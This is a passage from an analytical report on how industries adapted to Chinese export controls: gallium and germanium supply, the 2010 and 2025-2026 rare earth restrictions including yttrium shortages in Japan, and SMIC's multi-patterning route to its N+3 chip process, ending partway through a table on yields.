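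These imports fell by 74 percent between 2022 and 2025, while reported consumption stayed almost flat. The controls probably don't explain most of that drop, because the largest part came in 2023, when licensing covered only five months, and because China had supplied few of the wafers. The import weights may also be wrong. The 2022 imports would have contained about 204 tons of gallium, more than China's net exports of 159 tons to the whole world that year. Still, a shortage at a Taiwanese or German factory could reduce the supply of wafers and finished devices to the United States without affecting the consumption figure.

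US imports of gallium metal rose by 14 tons in 2025, but reported consumption rose by only 0.3 tons and users' stocks did not grow. Some of the extra metal may have gone to traders, or it may have left the country again, which can't be checked because no export figures exist. Hart and Funaiole also note that Neo probably moves material back and forth between its Canadian and US plants, and customs may count it each time. The rise in imports is therefore weak evidence that US manufacturers had plenty of gallium.

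The data support a narrower claim than the Takshashila study makes. US factories that buy gallium directly probably got what they needed through 2025, at a higher price. It is unknown whether the country used as much gallium as before, counting the gallium in all the products it bought.

### Why higher prices bring little new metal

Bauxite, the main ore of aluminum, contains about 50 grams of gallium per ton. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, and some of the gallium dissolves with it. To recover the gallium, a refinery passes the liquid through a resin that binds gallium, then washes the gallium off the resin and purifies it. Many refineries have never installed this equipment.

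Suppose a refinery processes 4 million tons of bauxite a year and sells 2 million tons of alumina at $400 a ton, for $800 million. The bauxite contains 200 tons of gallium, of which the refinery could recover 40. At $300 per kilogram, the gallium would bring in $12 million, or 1.5 percent of the alumina revenue. At the record price, it would bring in $74 million. Neither amount would persuade the owner to refine more bauxite, but the second might justify adding gallium recovery equipment if the price lasted long enough to pay for it.

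Owners have good reason to doubt that the higher price will last. Schnebele estimates that China made 900 tons of primary gallium, the kind that comes from ore, in 2025 and had the capacity to make 1,600 tons. China could use the spare capacity to undercut a new competitor just as it opened. Most producers elsewhere left the business after an earlier surge in Chinese supply, and output outside China was only 9 tons in both 2024 and 2025 despite the higher price. Factories in other countries could supposedly make another 100 tons a year, but several have been idle for about a decade.

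The resin used to extract gallium is also a chokepoint. The Chinese company Sunresin makes up to 90 percent of the world's supply, according to CSIS, and alternatives cost more and wear out sooner. As written, China's new control covers extraction technology and techniques, but industry sources told CSIS that exports of the best resin had also stopped. A country with plenty of bauxite may therefore need a substitute for the resin before it can produce gallium to replace restricted supplies.

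Germanium has the same weakness. A zinc mine in Tennessee, whose ore supplied germanium to a smelter at Clarksville, suspended work in November 2023. Tolcin reports that the average price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 per kilogram that year to $4,100 in 2025, but the increase was not enough to reopen the mine.

### The Geological Survey's forecast

Before the US ban, Nassar and colleagues at the Geological Survey estimated what would happen if China stopped all its exports of the two metals for a year. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) first calculates a new price. In its model, consumption outside China falls as the price rises, and production outside China increases:

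share of supply lost = r^a − r^(−b)

fall in consumption = 1 − r^(−b)

In this formula, r is the new price divided by the old one, a is the price elasticity of supply (how much production responds to price), and b is the price elasticity of demand (how much consumption responds to price), without its minus sign. The share lost is the share of supply still missing after companies and governments release their stocks. From past data, USGS estimated a at 0.40 and b at 0.53 for gallium, and a at 0.69 and b at 0.245 for germanium.

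In the model, the price of gallium rises to about 2.6 times its old level and consumption falls by 39.5 percent. At that price, the formula gives a loss of about 86 percent of the original supply. Consumption falls by less than this because, in the model, production outside China rises within a year by 46 percent of the original supply, replacing more than half of what was lost.

The next step assumes that US supply falls by the same percentage as supply elsewhere. The model then keeps the output of 405 US industries as close to normal as the available metal allows. The estimated loss is $3.1 billion for gallium, or 0.013 percent of US GDP, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. It is $0.4 billion for germanium and $3.4 billion for both together, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9 billion for the combined loss. CSIS cites only the high estimate for gallium.

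The model allows for some substitution because its demand elasticity includes short-term changes by companies that use the metals directly. Their customers cannot adjust in the same way. For example, a telecommunications company can't switch from fiber-optic cable to wireless equipment. The model also treats different forms of each metal as interchangeable, which makes substitution look easier than it is. Nassar told Metal Tech News (2024) that the results covered the near term, and that new supplies or substitute materials often take far longer.

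China did not stop every export, but 2025 came close enough for a rough comparison:

| | Forecast for a complete stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price outside China | About 2.6 times the old price | More than 6 times by April 2026 |
| US gallium consumption | Down 39.5% | Up 2% in 2025, as reported |
| Germanium price | Up 26% | Up 400% in Europe at its peak |
| US germanium consumption | Down 5.5% | Unknown; net imports down 26% in 2025 |

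The forecast underestimated prices and, as far as the data show, overestimated the loss of US gallium use. Primary production outside China did not rise as forecast, which would push the price higher. Buyers also stocked up during the shortage, and the model did not include that extra demand. For germanium, it assumed that existing stocks could cover 58 percent of China's net exports. Either the stocks were smaller than that, or their owners preferred to keep them.

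Nearly all of the forecast damage came from lost production. Higher prices accounted for only 6.1 percent of the gallium loss and 2.2 percent of the germanium loss. If US factories kept getting gallium in 2025, most of the predicted $3.1 billion loss did not happen. Even the full $3.1 billion would be too small to find in GDP figures.

### New supply outside China

Several companies plan to produce gallium outside China. The largest committed project is at an alumina refinery in Greece owned by Metlen, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). An unnamed US technology company has already bought a quarter of the planned output. That would be 12.5 tons a year, or about two thirds of reported US consumption.

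| Project | Planned gallium output per year | Planned start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metlen, Greece | 50 tons | 2027, full output by 2028 | Move the Needle |
| Stade refinery, Germany | 40 tons | Restart by 2027 | CSIS |
| Alumina refineries in Western Australia | Up to 40 tons | No date | CSIS |
| Rio Tinto, Quebec | 40 tons | No date | CSIS |
| Kazakhstan | 15 tons | Second half of 2026 | CSIS |
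| MTM Critical Metals, Texas (from scrap) | Not stated | Early 2026 | CSIS |

CSIS expects these and similar projects to add up to 170 tons a year. China's net exports were 159 tons in 2022, so the new plants could eventually replace all of them. But Hart and Funaiole expect the US-backed projects to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest, almost four years after licensing began. By comparison, Korean chipmakers needed two to three months to start using replacement hydrogen fluoride.

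New germanium supply is less certain. In late 2023, the operator of a plant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed it could supply 30 percent of the world's germanium from old smelter waste, but USGS could not tell whether the plant had produced any. The owner of the Clarksville smelter proposed a $150 million plant to meet up to 80 percent of US needs for gallium and germanium, but put it on hold in October 2023 because of financing and engineering problems. State support may revive some of these projects, but they will still be years late.

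### Other materials

Manufacturers can replace gallium in some products, though performance usually suffers. Silicon transistors switch more slowly than gallium nitride ones, so a power converter that uses them has to be larger or waste more electricity. Using silicon converters in a data center would raise power and cooling bills, but the AI processors would work as before.

Silicon amplifiers can compete with gallium arsenide in mid-range 3G phones, according to Schnebele. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in infrared lasers at some wavelengths. Silicon also works in solar cells, but the gallium-based cells on satellites are more efficient. Helium-neon lasers can replace some visible-light laser diodes, though they are much bulkier and need two gases that have also had shortages. Many military radars have no good alternative to gallium.

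Manufacturers can replace the germanium metal in infrared lenses with chalcogenide glass, but many types of this glass contain some germanium. Germanium is harder to replace in optical fiber because it raises the refractive index of the core, which keeps the light inside. Tolcin lists no substitute for it in fiber.

Some of the remaining substitutes for each metal contain the other. Gallium arsenide can replace germanium in certain electronics, and silicon-germanium can replace gallium arsenide in some transistors. Either switch might help if China restricted only one metal, but its controls have covered both from the start.

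## Redesign and new mines: rare earths after 2010

China's gallium and germanium controls are only three years old, too recent to show how far buyers adjust over a decade, but the record for rare earths goes back to 2010, when China interrupted exports to Japan. Users redesigned products, mines in other countries raised their output, and the market recovered in about two years. HumanProgress, an advocacy site, cited this history when China announced new controls in April 2025, arguing that markets can quickly undermine such leverage. The new controls have been much harder to get around for at least some of the elements they cover.

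Those elements are mostly heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Most ores contain far less of them than of light rare earths such as cerium and neodymium.

### The embargo of September 2010

On September 7, 2010, the Japanese coast guard arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. China canceled cultural exchanges and shelved joint energy plans, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. From about September 21, Japanese companies had trouble getting rare earths out of Chinese ports. Three days later, the newspaper Asahi reported that an executive in China said customs officials had given instructions to "stop exports until the 29th", according to ChinaTalk's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), from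 the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), says the stoppage lasted nearly two months.

Chinese officials denied that there was an embargo, and some researchers have doubted it too. According to Vekasi's *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (2018), Johnston argued in 2013 that the disruptions in Japan's imports did not fit a ban. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*, an article from the Australian National University, also questioned the usual account. In 2010 Ifri suggested that China's export quota could explain the disruptions. China had limited that year's rare earth exports to just over 30,000 metric tons, 40 percent less than in 2009, and exporters had almost used up the quota.

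The best evidence for an embargo is a Japanese government survey from October 2010. Vekasi reports that 66 of 152 companies replied, and that all 31 that traded in rare earths had run into difficulties. Of these, 45 percent said customs had held their goods in the bonded area, 35 percent said customs had refused their export licenses, and 25 percent said they could not complete new licensing procedures. Japanese businesses had a motive to exaggerate, and more than half the companies did not reply.

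But a used-up quota does not explain why shipments resumed in November, because the next quota didn't start until January. China very probably stopped exports on purpose. If customs officers acted on informal orders, they may have enforced them unevenly, which would leave a confusing pattern in the trade data.

### The price spike of 2011

The stoppage itself removed little material from the market. Japan took 50 to 60 percent of China's rare earth exports, or 15,000 to 18,000 tons a year under the 2010 quota. A two-month stoppage therefore held back at most 3,000 tons, about 2 percent of annual world output.

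The quotas lasted much longer. Vekasi notes that in July 2010, before the arrest, China announced a 72 percent cut in export quotas for the rest of the year. It kept the annual quota near the reduced level through 2014.

Prices peaked in the summer of 2011, well after shipments to Japan had resumed. Cerium, one of the most abundant rare earths, rose 36-fold, from $4.15 per kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 at its peak, according to HumanProgress. The quota may explain this increase. Because it limited total tonnage, an exporter could earn more by filling it with dysprosium than with cerium, so foreign buyers of the cheap elements may have lost much of their supply.

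### How quickly each response worked

The time lag, response speed and maximum magnitude in the shortfall formula come from a study of this episode by Sprecher and colleagues. They examined neodymium-iron-boron magnets, used in electric cars, wind turbines and computer hard drives. They followed 40 companies and other organizations, from mines to manufacturers of finished products, through news articles, press releases and annual reports. They recorded 220 dated events and sorted them by type of response. From the dates, they could measure, for example, how long a company took to open a mine after announcing it. They also interviewed 16 experts and obtained production statistics from the industry.

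| Response | Time lag | Response speed | Maximum magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution by magnet users | Months to 5 years | 10% of the market per year | 20–50% of the market |
| Less dysprosium in each magnet | 2–3 years of research, then 1–5 years to put into use | 15% of the market per year | Half the dysprosium content |
| New mining outside China | About 1 year at existing mines, 4–13 years at new ones | 4% of the market per year | Limited by reserves |
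| Recycling | 5–8 years | Under 1% of the market per year | Limited by past production and collection |
| Stocks | None | Immediate | Limited by the size of the stock |

The supply chain as a whole recovered in just under two years, which roughly fits the speeds in the table. Sprecher and colleagues put the production shortfall at 20,000 tons, or about 15 percent of world output before the crisis. Substitution and new mining together replaced about 14 percent of the market per year, so once started they would have closed the gap in 13 months. Adding a lag of six months to a year before they started gives a total of one and a half to two years. The comparison is loose because the substitution figure is for magnets, while the production figures cover all rare earths.

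Sprecher and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy, since the industry is secretive and companies behaved very differently. Substitution could therefore be several times faster or slower than 10 percent a year. The upper limit of 20 to 50 percent is what interviewees thought realistic, but users willing to redesign whole systems could in principle replace every magnet. Prices were also high only briefly, so the study can't show how far users would go under a permanent restriction.

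### Changing the magnet

For users who could not afford the best neodymium magnets, the quickest option was to switch to a lower grade. Others switched to samarium-cobalt magnets, and one large supplier told Sprecher and colleagues that about 10 percent of its customers had done so. The extra demand raised the price of samarium-cobalt magnets by about 10 percent, including for companies that had always used them.

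About two years after the crisis, several makers of audio equipment and factory machinery had almost completely stopped using rare earth magnets. Where space allowed, manufacturers could instead use a larger magnet without dysprosium. One patent describes one that does the same job at twice the size.

The delay depended more on the product than on the magnet inside it. Interviewees said that consumer goods companies could replace a component within several months if they needed no major research. They said carmakers needed about a year because of strict regulation, and aerospace and defense companies needed up to five years. Chipmakers resemble the slower industries because their approval tests take a long time.

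Magnet makers found a way to use less dysprosium, which keeps neodymium magnets from losing their magnetism at high temperatures. They had been mixing it into the whole alloy, but demagnetization tends to begin at the edges of the tiny crystals, or grains, that make up a magnet. With grain boundary diffusion, they let dysprosium seep in along those edges, where it is most effective. Within three years, they had cut the dysprosium content of some magnets by as much as half.

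They could do this quickly because they had already finished the basic research. They had developed a method for making magnets withstand more heat, but it cost too much to use while dysprosium was cheap. The research had taken two to three years, and moving from small-scale to volume production took another 6 to 24 months. A company that started from nothing in 2010 would have needed at least two and a half years to reach volume production, and its customers would then have had to design the magnets into their products.

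### New mines and recycled magnets

Rare earth production outside China rose from 3,500 tons before the crisis to 16,000 tons in 2014. Official production in China fell from 130,000 to 95,000 tons over about the same period. Sprecher and colleagues attribute most of the early growth to existing mines that produced other metals and began recovering rare earths too once it was worthwhile. The new mines announced by dozens of small exploration companies got most of the publicity, but output began to grow within a year, which is too soon for a new mine.

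By-product supply therefore responded much faster for rare earths than for gallium. A mine that already digs up rare earths can start selling them fairly soon if its owner has the equipment and a buyer. Even so, the largest one-year increase outside China was 5,000 tons.

Recycling attracted much interest but produced very little. It accounted for as many events in the database as substitution and changes to magnet materials combined, and companies announced at least seven recycling plants between 2011 and 2013. Interviewees estimated that a new recycler would need five to eight years to reach 40 tons a year from old hard drives, and another two to ten years to increase that tenfold. Most products contain only a small magnet, so removing it by hand is rarely profitable. Magnets also come in many alloys, which makes it hard to turn a mixed batch into good new ones.

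The Japanese government seems to have expected more from recycling. It set aside about 42 billion yen ($513 million) to reduce dependence on Chinese rare earths. Vekasi reports that of the 160 projects that qualified, 62 were for recycling, 65 for using less or finding substitutes, and only 7 for new sources of supply. These counts don't show how the money was divided, but Japan's most successful new source came from a single large investment. In 2011 Japan put $250 million into the Australian mining company Lynas, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*.

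### Panic buying

Sprecher and colleagues would have expected a smaller price shock, given the stocks companies held and how easy substitution was. They attribute much of the difference to stockpiling. Many buyers feared their stocks would run out before they could redesign products or find new suppliers, so they bought more at almost any price. Japanese carmakers, for instance, started building a dysprosium reserve at the height of the crisis.

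If every Japanese buyer had added one year's supply, they would have needed roughly 15,000 to 18,000 extra tons in total, almost as much as the production shortfall. Only some did so, but even if companies responsible for a third of Japanese use had added a year's supply, the gap would have grown by at least a quarter.

Other companies besides Santoku also lost money on stock bought at peak prices. An interviewee put the losses at billions of yen for smaller companies in that part of the supply chain, and tens of billions for larger ones. After 2012, substitution and new mining more than filled the gap. Demand was therefore lower than it would have been without a crisis, while companies held unusually large stocks.

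Interviewees generally recommended keeping three to nine months' supply in reserve. When the study came out in 2017, Japanese carmakers held six to twelve months' supply, while European companies still held only two to five weeks'.

### Why the embargo failed

China controlled nearly all rare earth production, so in theory it had an excellent chance of making an embargo work. Gholz and Hughes chose the episode for that reason in *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021), and found that market adjustments had kept down the cost to Japan. Gholz's earlier *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) gives three reasons the embargo failed: new supply was already on the way, some exports got past enforcement, and users adapted.

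The record supports him on new supply. Lynas and the American company Molycorp had projects under way before the crisis. The Japanese trading company Sumitomo agreed to develop rare earths in Kazakhstan in June 2010, three months before the arrest, and opened its first plant there in 2012. The earlier export quotas had given these companies a reason to invest.

Enforcement was difficult because China had more than 2,000 rare earth mines, some of them illegal. Smugglers moved part of the output abroad, and Vekasi notes that many of the rare earths Japan imported from Vietnam originally came from Chinese mines. Sprecher and colleagues left this trade out of their measurements because no reliable figures exist, though they know some companies bought illegal material. Official statistics therefore probably overstate how much supply was lost.

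*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* shows that the restrictions prompted foreign users to innovate. Some users also adapted by giving up rare earths they had never really needed. Oil refiners used them in catalysts that break heavy oil into gasoline, and Gholz found that some stopped when prices rose. Glassmakers replaced cerium oxide in polishing powder with other materials, including zirconium, according to Ifri. Because the quota limited total weight, a ton of cerium that glassmakers no longer bought could make room for a ton of neodymium. Under a licensing system that treats each element separately, buying less cerium would not free up any neodymium.

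The embargo may still have achieved its immediate aim. Japan released the captain within days of the first press reports, long before anyone could have redesigned a magnet or opened a mine, though it may have had other reasons for releasing him. A government that wants a quick concession may not care whether its customers can find substitutes within two years. China did not get its way over the islands, which the two countries still dispute.

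Over the longer term, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from more than 90 percent before the crisis to about 60 percent by weight in early 2018. Japan's customs data don't separate most of the elements, however, so this fall could hide continued dependence on China for the heavy ones. Vekasi modeled monthly trade from 2005 to 2014 and found that quotas and prices did not fully explain Japan's efforts to diversify. The United States, which faced a similar market but no embargo, diversified less.

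### The controls of 2025

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licenses for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) points out that the list omitted neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets. Foreign companies had learned to mine these light elements after 2010. Because samarium was restricted, the samarium-cobalt magnets that had helped some users in 2010 were no longer a safe alternative.

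Carmakers soon ran short of parts. CSIS reports disruptions at American, European and Japanese companies, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift model. But Sanderson found that over 2025 as a whole, the controls did little to reduce China's exports of finished magnets. Exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. British companies mostly suffered delays rather than a complete loss of supply.

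This pattern suits China's industrial policy, which favors selling magnets over the materials to make them. A foreign carmaker can keep its factory running by buying Chinese magnets, so it has less need for a substitute. A foreign magnet maker that can't get dysprosium loses its customers to a Chinese competitor. The restriction therefore weakens the companies that could one day replace Chinese supply.

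In October 2025, China added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list and extended the rules to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. After trade talks with the United States, it suspended these October measures for a year. On November 9, 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the two governments were still negotiating a broader trade deal. The suspension does not cover the April 2025 licenses. Sanderson expects China to keep those whatever happens in the talks, because they let it influence other countries while it keeps selling magnets.

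Japan is in a worse position. On January 6, 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response, China banned exports to Japan of any dual-use goods that could strengthen its military. Civilian buyers have lost supplies too. China exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan in May, and Japanese magnet production suffered, according to ThreatCluster's *China's Rare Earth Export Curbs Impact Japan's Supply Chain* (2026), a summary of reports by Nikkei and Bloomberg.

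### Yttrium in chipmaking equipment

Yttrium is probably the most important element on the April list for chipmakers. Etching machines use plasma, an electrically charged gas, which also eats away at the machine's own parts. Tiny particles can then fall onto the wafers and ruin chips. Equipment makers protect the parts with yttrium oxide or similar coatings. A fab that could not replace worn parts might run them longer, at the risk of a lower yield.

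China exported 18 tons of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tons in the same months of 2025. These figures come from 王 (2026), *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. Japan turned to South Korea, the United States and other countries, but its total imports still fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tons, which implies about 980 tons a year earlier. Supply from outside China therefore roughly tripled, from about 90 to 276 tons, but replaced only about a fifth of the lost Chinese supply.

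Even that fifth may not last. Ramón Barúa, who runs the mining company Aclara, thinks the yttrium on sale outside China is probably stock from before the controls. If so, hardly any of what Japan's new sellers supply is new production. Closing a 70 percent gap would take five years at the combined speed of 14 percent a year that Sprecher and colleagues measured for magnets.

By November, yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a ton in Europe and only $9,144 in China. The 887 tons that Japan bought in the first nine months of 2025 would cost about $1 billion at the European price, compared with $8 million at the Chinese price. Buyers in aviation, ceramics and chipmaking would share that bill. Chip companies could surely pay their part, but they have trouble finding the material at any price.

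The price gap also suggests smugglers are having less success than around 2010. Anyone who could get a ton from China to Europe would gain more than $1.1 million. China has since consolidated its rare earth industry into two state-owned companies, which makes exports easier to control. 王 adds that some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even when they have a license, because they fear the goods might reach a prohibited user.

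So far, the shortage has hit coating companies harder than chipmakers. In February, two North American coating companies said they had paused some production, and one had stopped taking orders from small and foreign customers. Mitsui Kinzoku, which makes coating materials for chip equipment in Japan, said in August that it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China. Kioxia, a Japanese memory chipmaker, reported no effect on production as of November. Large customers usually hold stocks and get served first, so a shortage can take many months to reach a fab.

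Opinions differ on how long that protection will last. *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an October Financial Times report in which Japanese officials and trading executives warned that the shortage could disrupt chip, car and defense production within months. Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out, but the country keeps the size of its reserves secret. On December 1, ETNews reported that a lack of parts made from germanium, another restricted mineral, was already disrupting the production of laser machines for chip factories.

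### Heavy rare earths and magnet factories

Japan had more reason than any other country to end its dependence on China, and 15 years to do so. In 2024 it still bought 63 percent of its imported rare earth metals from China, according to CSIS. Vekasi found about the same share for early 2018, although the two figures may not cover quite the same products. Progress seems to have slowed or stopped once the easiest changes were complete.

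The largest gap was in heavy rare earths. Sanderson found that companies outside China produced very little dysprosium on a commercial scale until 2025. One reason is that common ores contain little of the heavy rare earths. Yttrium, for example, makes up only about 0.2 percent of the rare earths in bastnaesite, the main ore at the Mountain Pass mine in California, and 2.5 percent of those in monazite. To replace the 869 tons of yttrium that Japan lost in nine months, a company would have to process bastnaesite containing more than 400,000 tons of rare earths, over three times the world's output in 2009, or monazite containing about 35,000 tons.

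Clay deposits contain much more of the heavy elements, and Myanmar is the largest source. But separating one rare earth from the others can take hundreds of chemical stages, and miners in Myanmar have long sent their material to China for separation. 王 reports an estimate by the research firm CRU that China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths. New mines in other countries don't help much if their ore still has to pass through Chinese plants.

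After 2010, mining became less concentrated in China, but Sprecher and colleagues found that magnet production became steadily more concentrated there. Other countries also lost skills in making the alloys, processing the powders and pressing them into magnets, according to Sanderson. RSIS's *Rare Earth and Southeast Asia* (2026) concludes that Japan can't quickly replace these later stages. The panic of 2010 led buyers to look for more ore, and when prices eased they had little reason to pay extra for magnets made outside China.

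New supplies of heavy rare earths are now arriving, but slowly. The Japanese trading company Sojitz began working with Lynas in 2011 and imported its first dysprosium and terbium from the Lynas plant in Malaysia 14 years later, in October 2025. Sojitz expects more heavy rare earths, including yttrium, in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Lynas plans to produce yttrium at the Malaysian plant by 2028. The French company Solvay has agreed to buy mixed rare earths containing yttrium from Brazil, with shipments due to start in 2028. In November 2026, USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado.

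## Making advanced chips without the best lithography machines

Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV lithography machines, so they use older DUV machines to expose the same layer several times, printing patterns that EUV can print in one exposure. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has used this method to fit slightly more transistors into a given area than TSMC does with its 6 nm process. But the chips take longer to make, more of them fail, and they are far behind chips made with the latest EUV processes. Some manufacturers accepted a similar tradeoff after 2010, when they stopped using dysprosium and used bigger magnets instead.

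### Machines China lost and machines it kept

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. Under US pressure, the Dutch government let the export license for the first one lapse in 2019.

The DUV controls came later, in stages, and with plenty of notice. In June 2023, ASML announced it would need Dutch licenses to export its best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. Immersion machines hold a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. The rule was due to take effect on September 1, but Asia Times reports that the Dutch government moved the deadline to January 1, 2024. On that day, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) announced that the government had also withdrawn part of a license for 2023 shipments.

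Later that month, ASML's finance chief told investors to expect no licenses for the better machines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). A handful of Chinese fabs would also lose access to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its own licensing rule to those two models, as Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* reports. The rule still allowed licensed sales, and a year later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that NXT:1980 machines were still reaching China, including some SMIC sites.

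Chinese companies used the notice to stock up. Their share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent, or about €2.4 billion, in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. If an immersion machine cost €70 million, that would pay for at most 35.

There is no public count of the immersion machines in China. In late 2023, ASML's China manager put the company's total there at around 1,400 machines, but that includes machines that measure patterns rather than print them. The figure of 600 in a Tom's Hardware headline came from a mistranslation, which the site later corrected.

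### How a fab prints lines finer than its light allows

Light spreads out as it passes through the fine openings of a mask, and a lens that misses too much of it can't form a sharp image. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern is:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Since k can't go below 0.25 and the best DUV machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, the limit for 193 nm light is 36 nm, or about 38 nm in practice. Each line also needs a gap of similar width, so the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, can't be much less than 76 nm. Most EUV machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm light lowers the limit to about 10 nm.

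The finest wiring in N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, has a pitch of 32.5 nm. A fab using DUV can print features that fine only with multi-patterning, which builds one layer from several coarser steps.

The simplest version splits the pattern over two exposures. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, then prints and etches the lines in between. The second exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the first. On a layer with 20 nm lines and 20 nm gaps, a shift of 3 nm leaves gaps of 23 nm and 17 nm, and a larger shift can make neighboring lines touch.

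Self-aligned quadruple patterning avoids that problem for the main lines. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred the numbers below for the fins in N+3, the upright strips of silicon that form its transistors. Ahmad and Wagner work for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs its own teardown laboratory.

1. The fab prints a row of temporary bars, one every 128 nm.
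2. It covers them with a thin, even film and etches straight down, which leaves film only on the sides of each bar.
3. It removes the bars. Two thin walls of film now stand where each bar was, one every 64 nm on average.
4. It treats those walls as new bars and repeats the process, which leaves one wall every 32 nm.
5. It uses extra masks to remove the walls that the circuit doesn't need, then etches the pattern into the layer below.

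A fab that skips the fourth step gets self-aligned double patterning, which works down to a pitch of about 38 nm. With all five steps, the limit is about 19 nm, according to newsletter writer chentfred in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*.

The bars determine where the walls form, so the fab doesn't have to align one set of lines with another. But if the bars are slightly too wide or the film slightly too thick, the error carries over into the final lines. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finest wires in N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

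The cuts also need accurate alignment and more masks. In a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024, chentfred counts up to five masks for one layer. For each mask, the fab has to coat, expose, develop, etch, clean and inspect the wafer again. Even a 1 percent loss per mask would compound to 18 percent over 20 extra masks.

Five exposures also take about five times as long on a lithography machine as one. A fab that relies on multi-patterning therefore needs more DUV machines to process the same number of wafers, which makes the controls on those machines more damaging.

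### From a mining chip to the Kirin 9030

In 2022, three years after the EUV license lapsed, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, identified SMIC's first known 7 nm-class chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine, South China Morning Post reported. In 2023, the firm found a chip made with SMIC's second 7 nm-class process, N+2, in a Huawei phone. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that TSMC and Intel had also made 7 nm chips without EUV, so SMIC was following a known route. SMIC's N+3 process appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones.

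Huawei, which designs phone processors and the Ascend line of AI chips, had more to lose than SMIC. TSMC made Huawei's best chips on N5, a 5 nm process that uses EUV, until US export controls ended that arrangement in late 2020. Huawei's flagship phones then went almost three years without a new processor of its own design, and the processor that arrived in 2023 used a less advanced process than its predecessor.

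To see what SMIC had achieved, Ahmad and Wagner compared electron microscope images of the Kirin 9030 with images of a phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process:

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimeter | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
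| Pitch of next wiring layer | 38 nm | about 57 nm |

The densities were calculated from measured dimensions, using the areas of two common circuits, a simple logic gate and a larger one that stores a bit. They therefore describe the process better than they describe any whole chip.

SMIC needed quadruple patterning for its lowest wiring layer, while N6 needs only double patterning. SMIC also saved space by placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the transistor, which N6 doesn't do. N+3's 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's newest laptop processors, but N+3 is still 38 percent less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, because density also depends on the other layers.

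### Whether N+3 counts as 5 nm

Names like "5 nm" no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip, so the label depends on a comparison with other companies' processes. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), which TechInsights published a week later, describes N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm class.

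These statements are compatible because a process can approach 5 nm without reaching it. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's N5 at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimeter, which makes N+3 about 18 percent less dense. N+3's density puts it in the 6 nm class. Five years after losing access to TSMC, Huawei still had a less dense process than the one it used in 2020.

### Yield, price, time and speed

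SMIC doesn't publish its yields or production costs. The available figures come from analysts, unnamed industry sources and people who test finished products. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates yield. In Tom's Hardware, *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* repeats price and yield claims that industry sources made to the Financial Times, and *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites JP Morgan's estimate of production time. The research group Epoch AI compares the published specifications of AI chips.

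| | SMIC or Huawei | Comparison | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield on N+3 | About 20% (2025) | – | Analyst estimate (TrendForce) |
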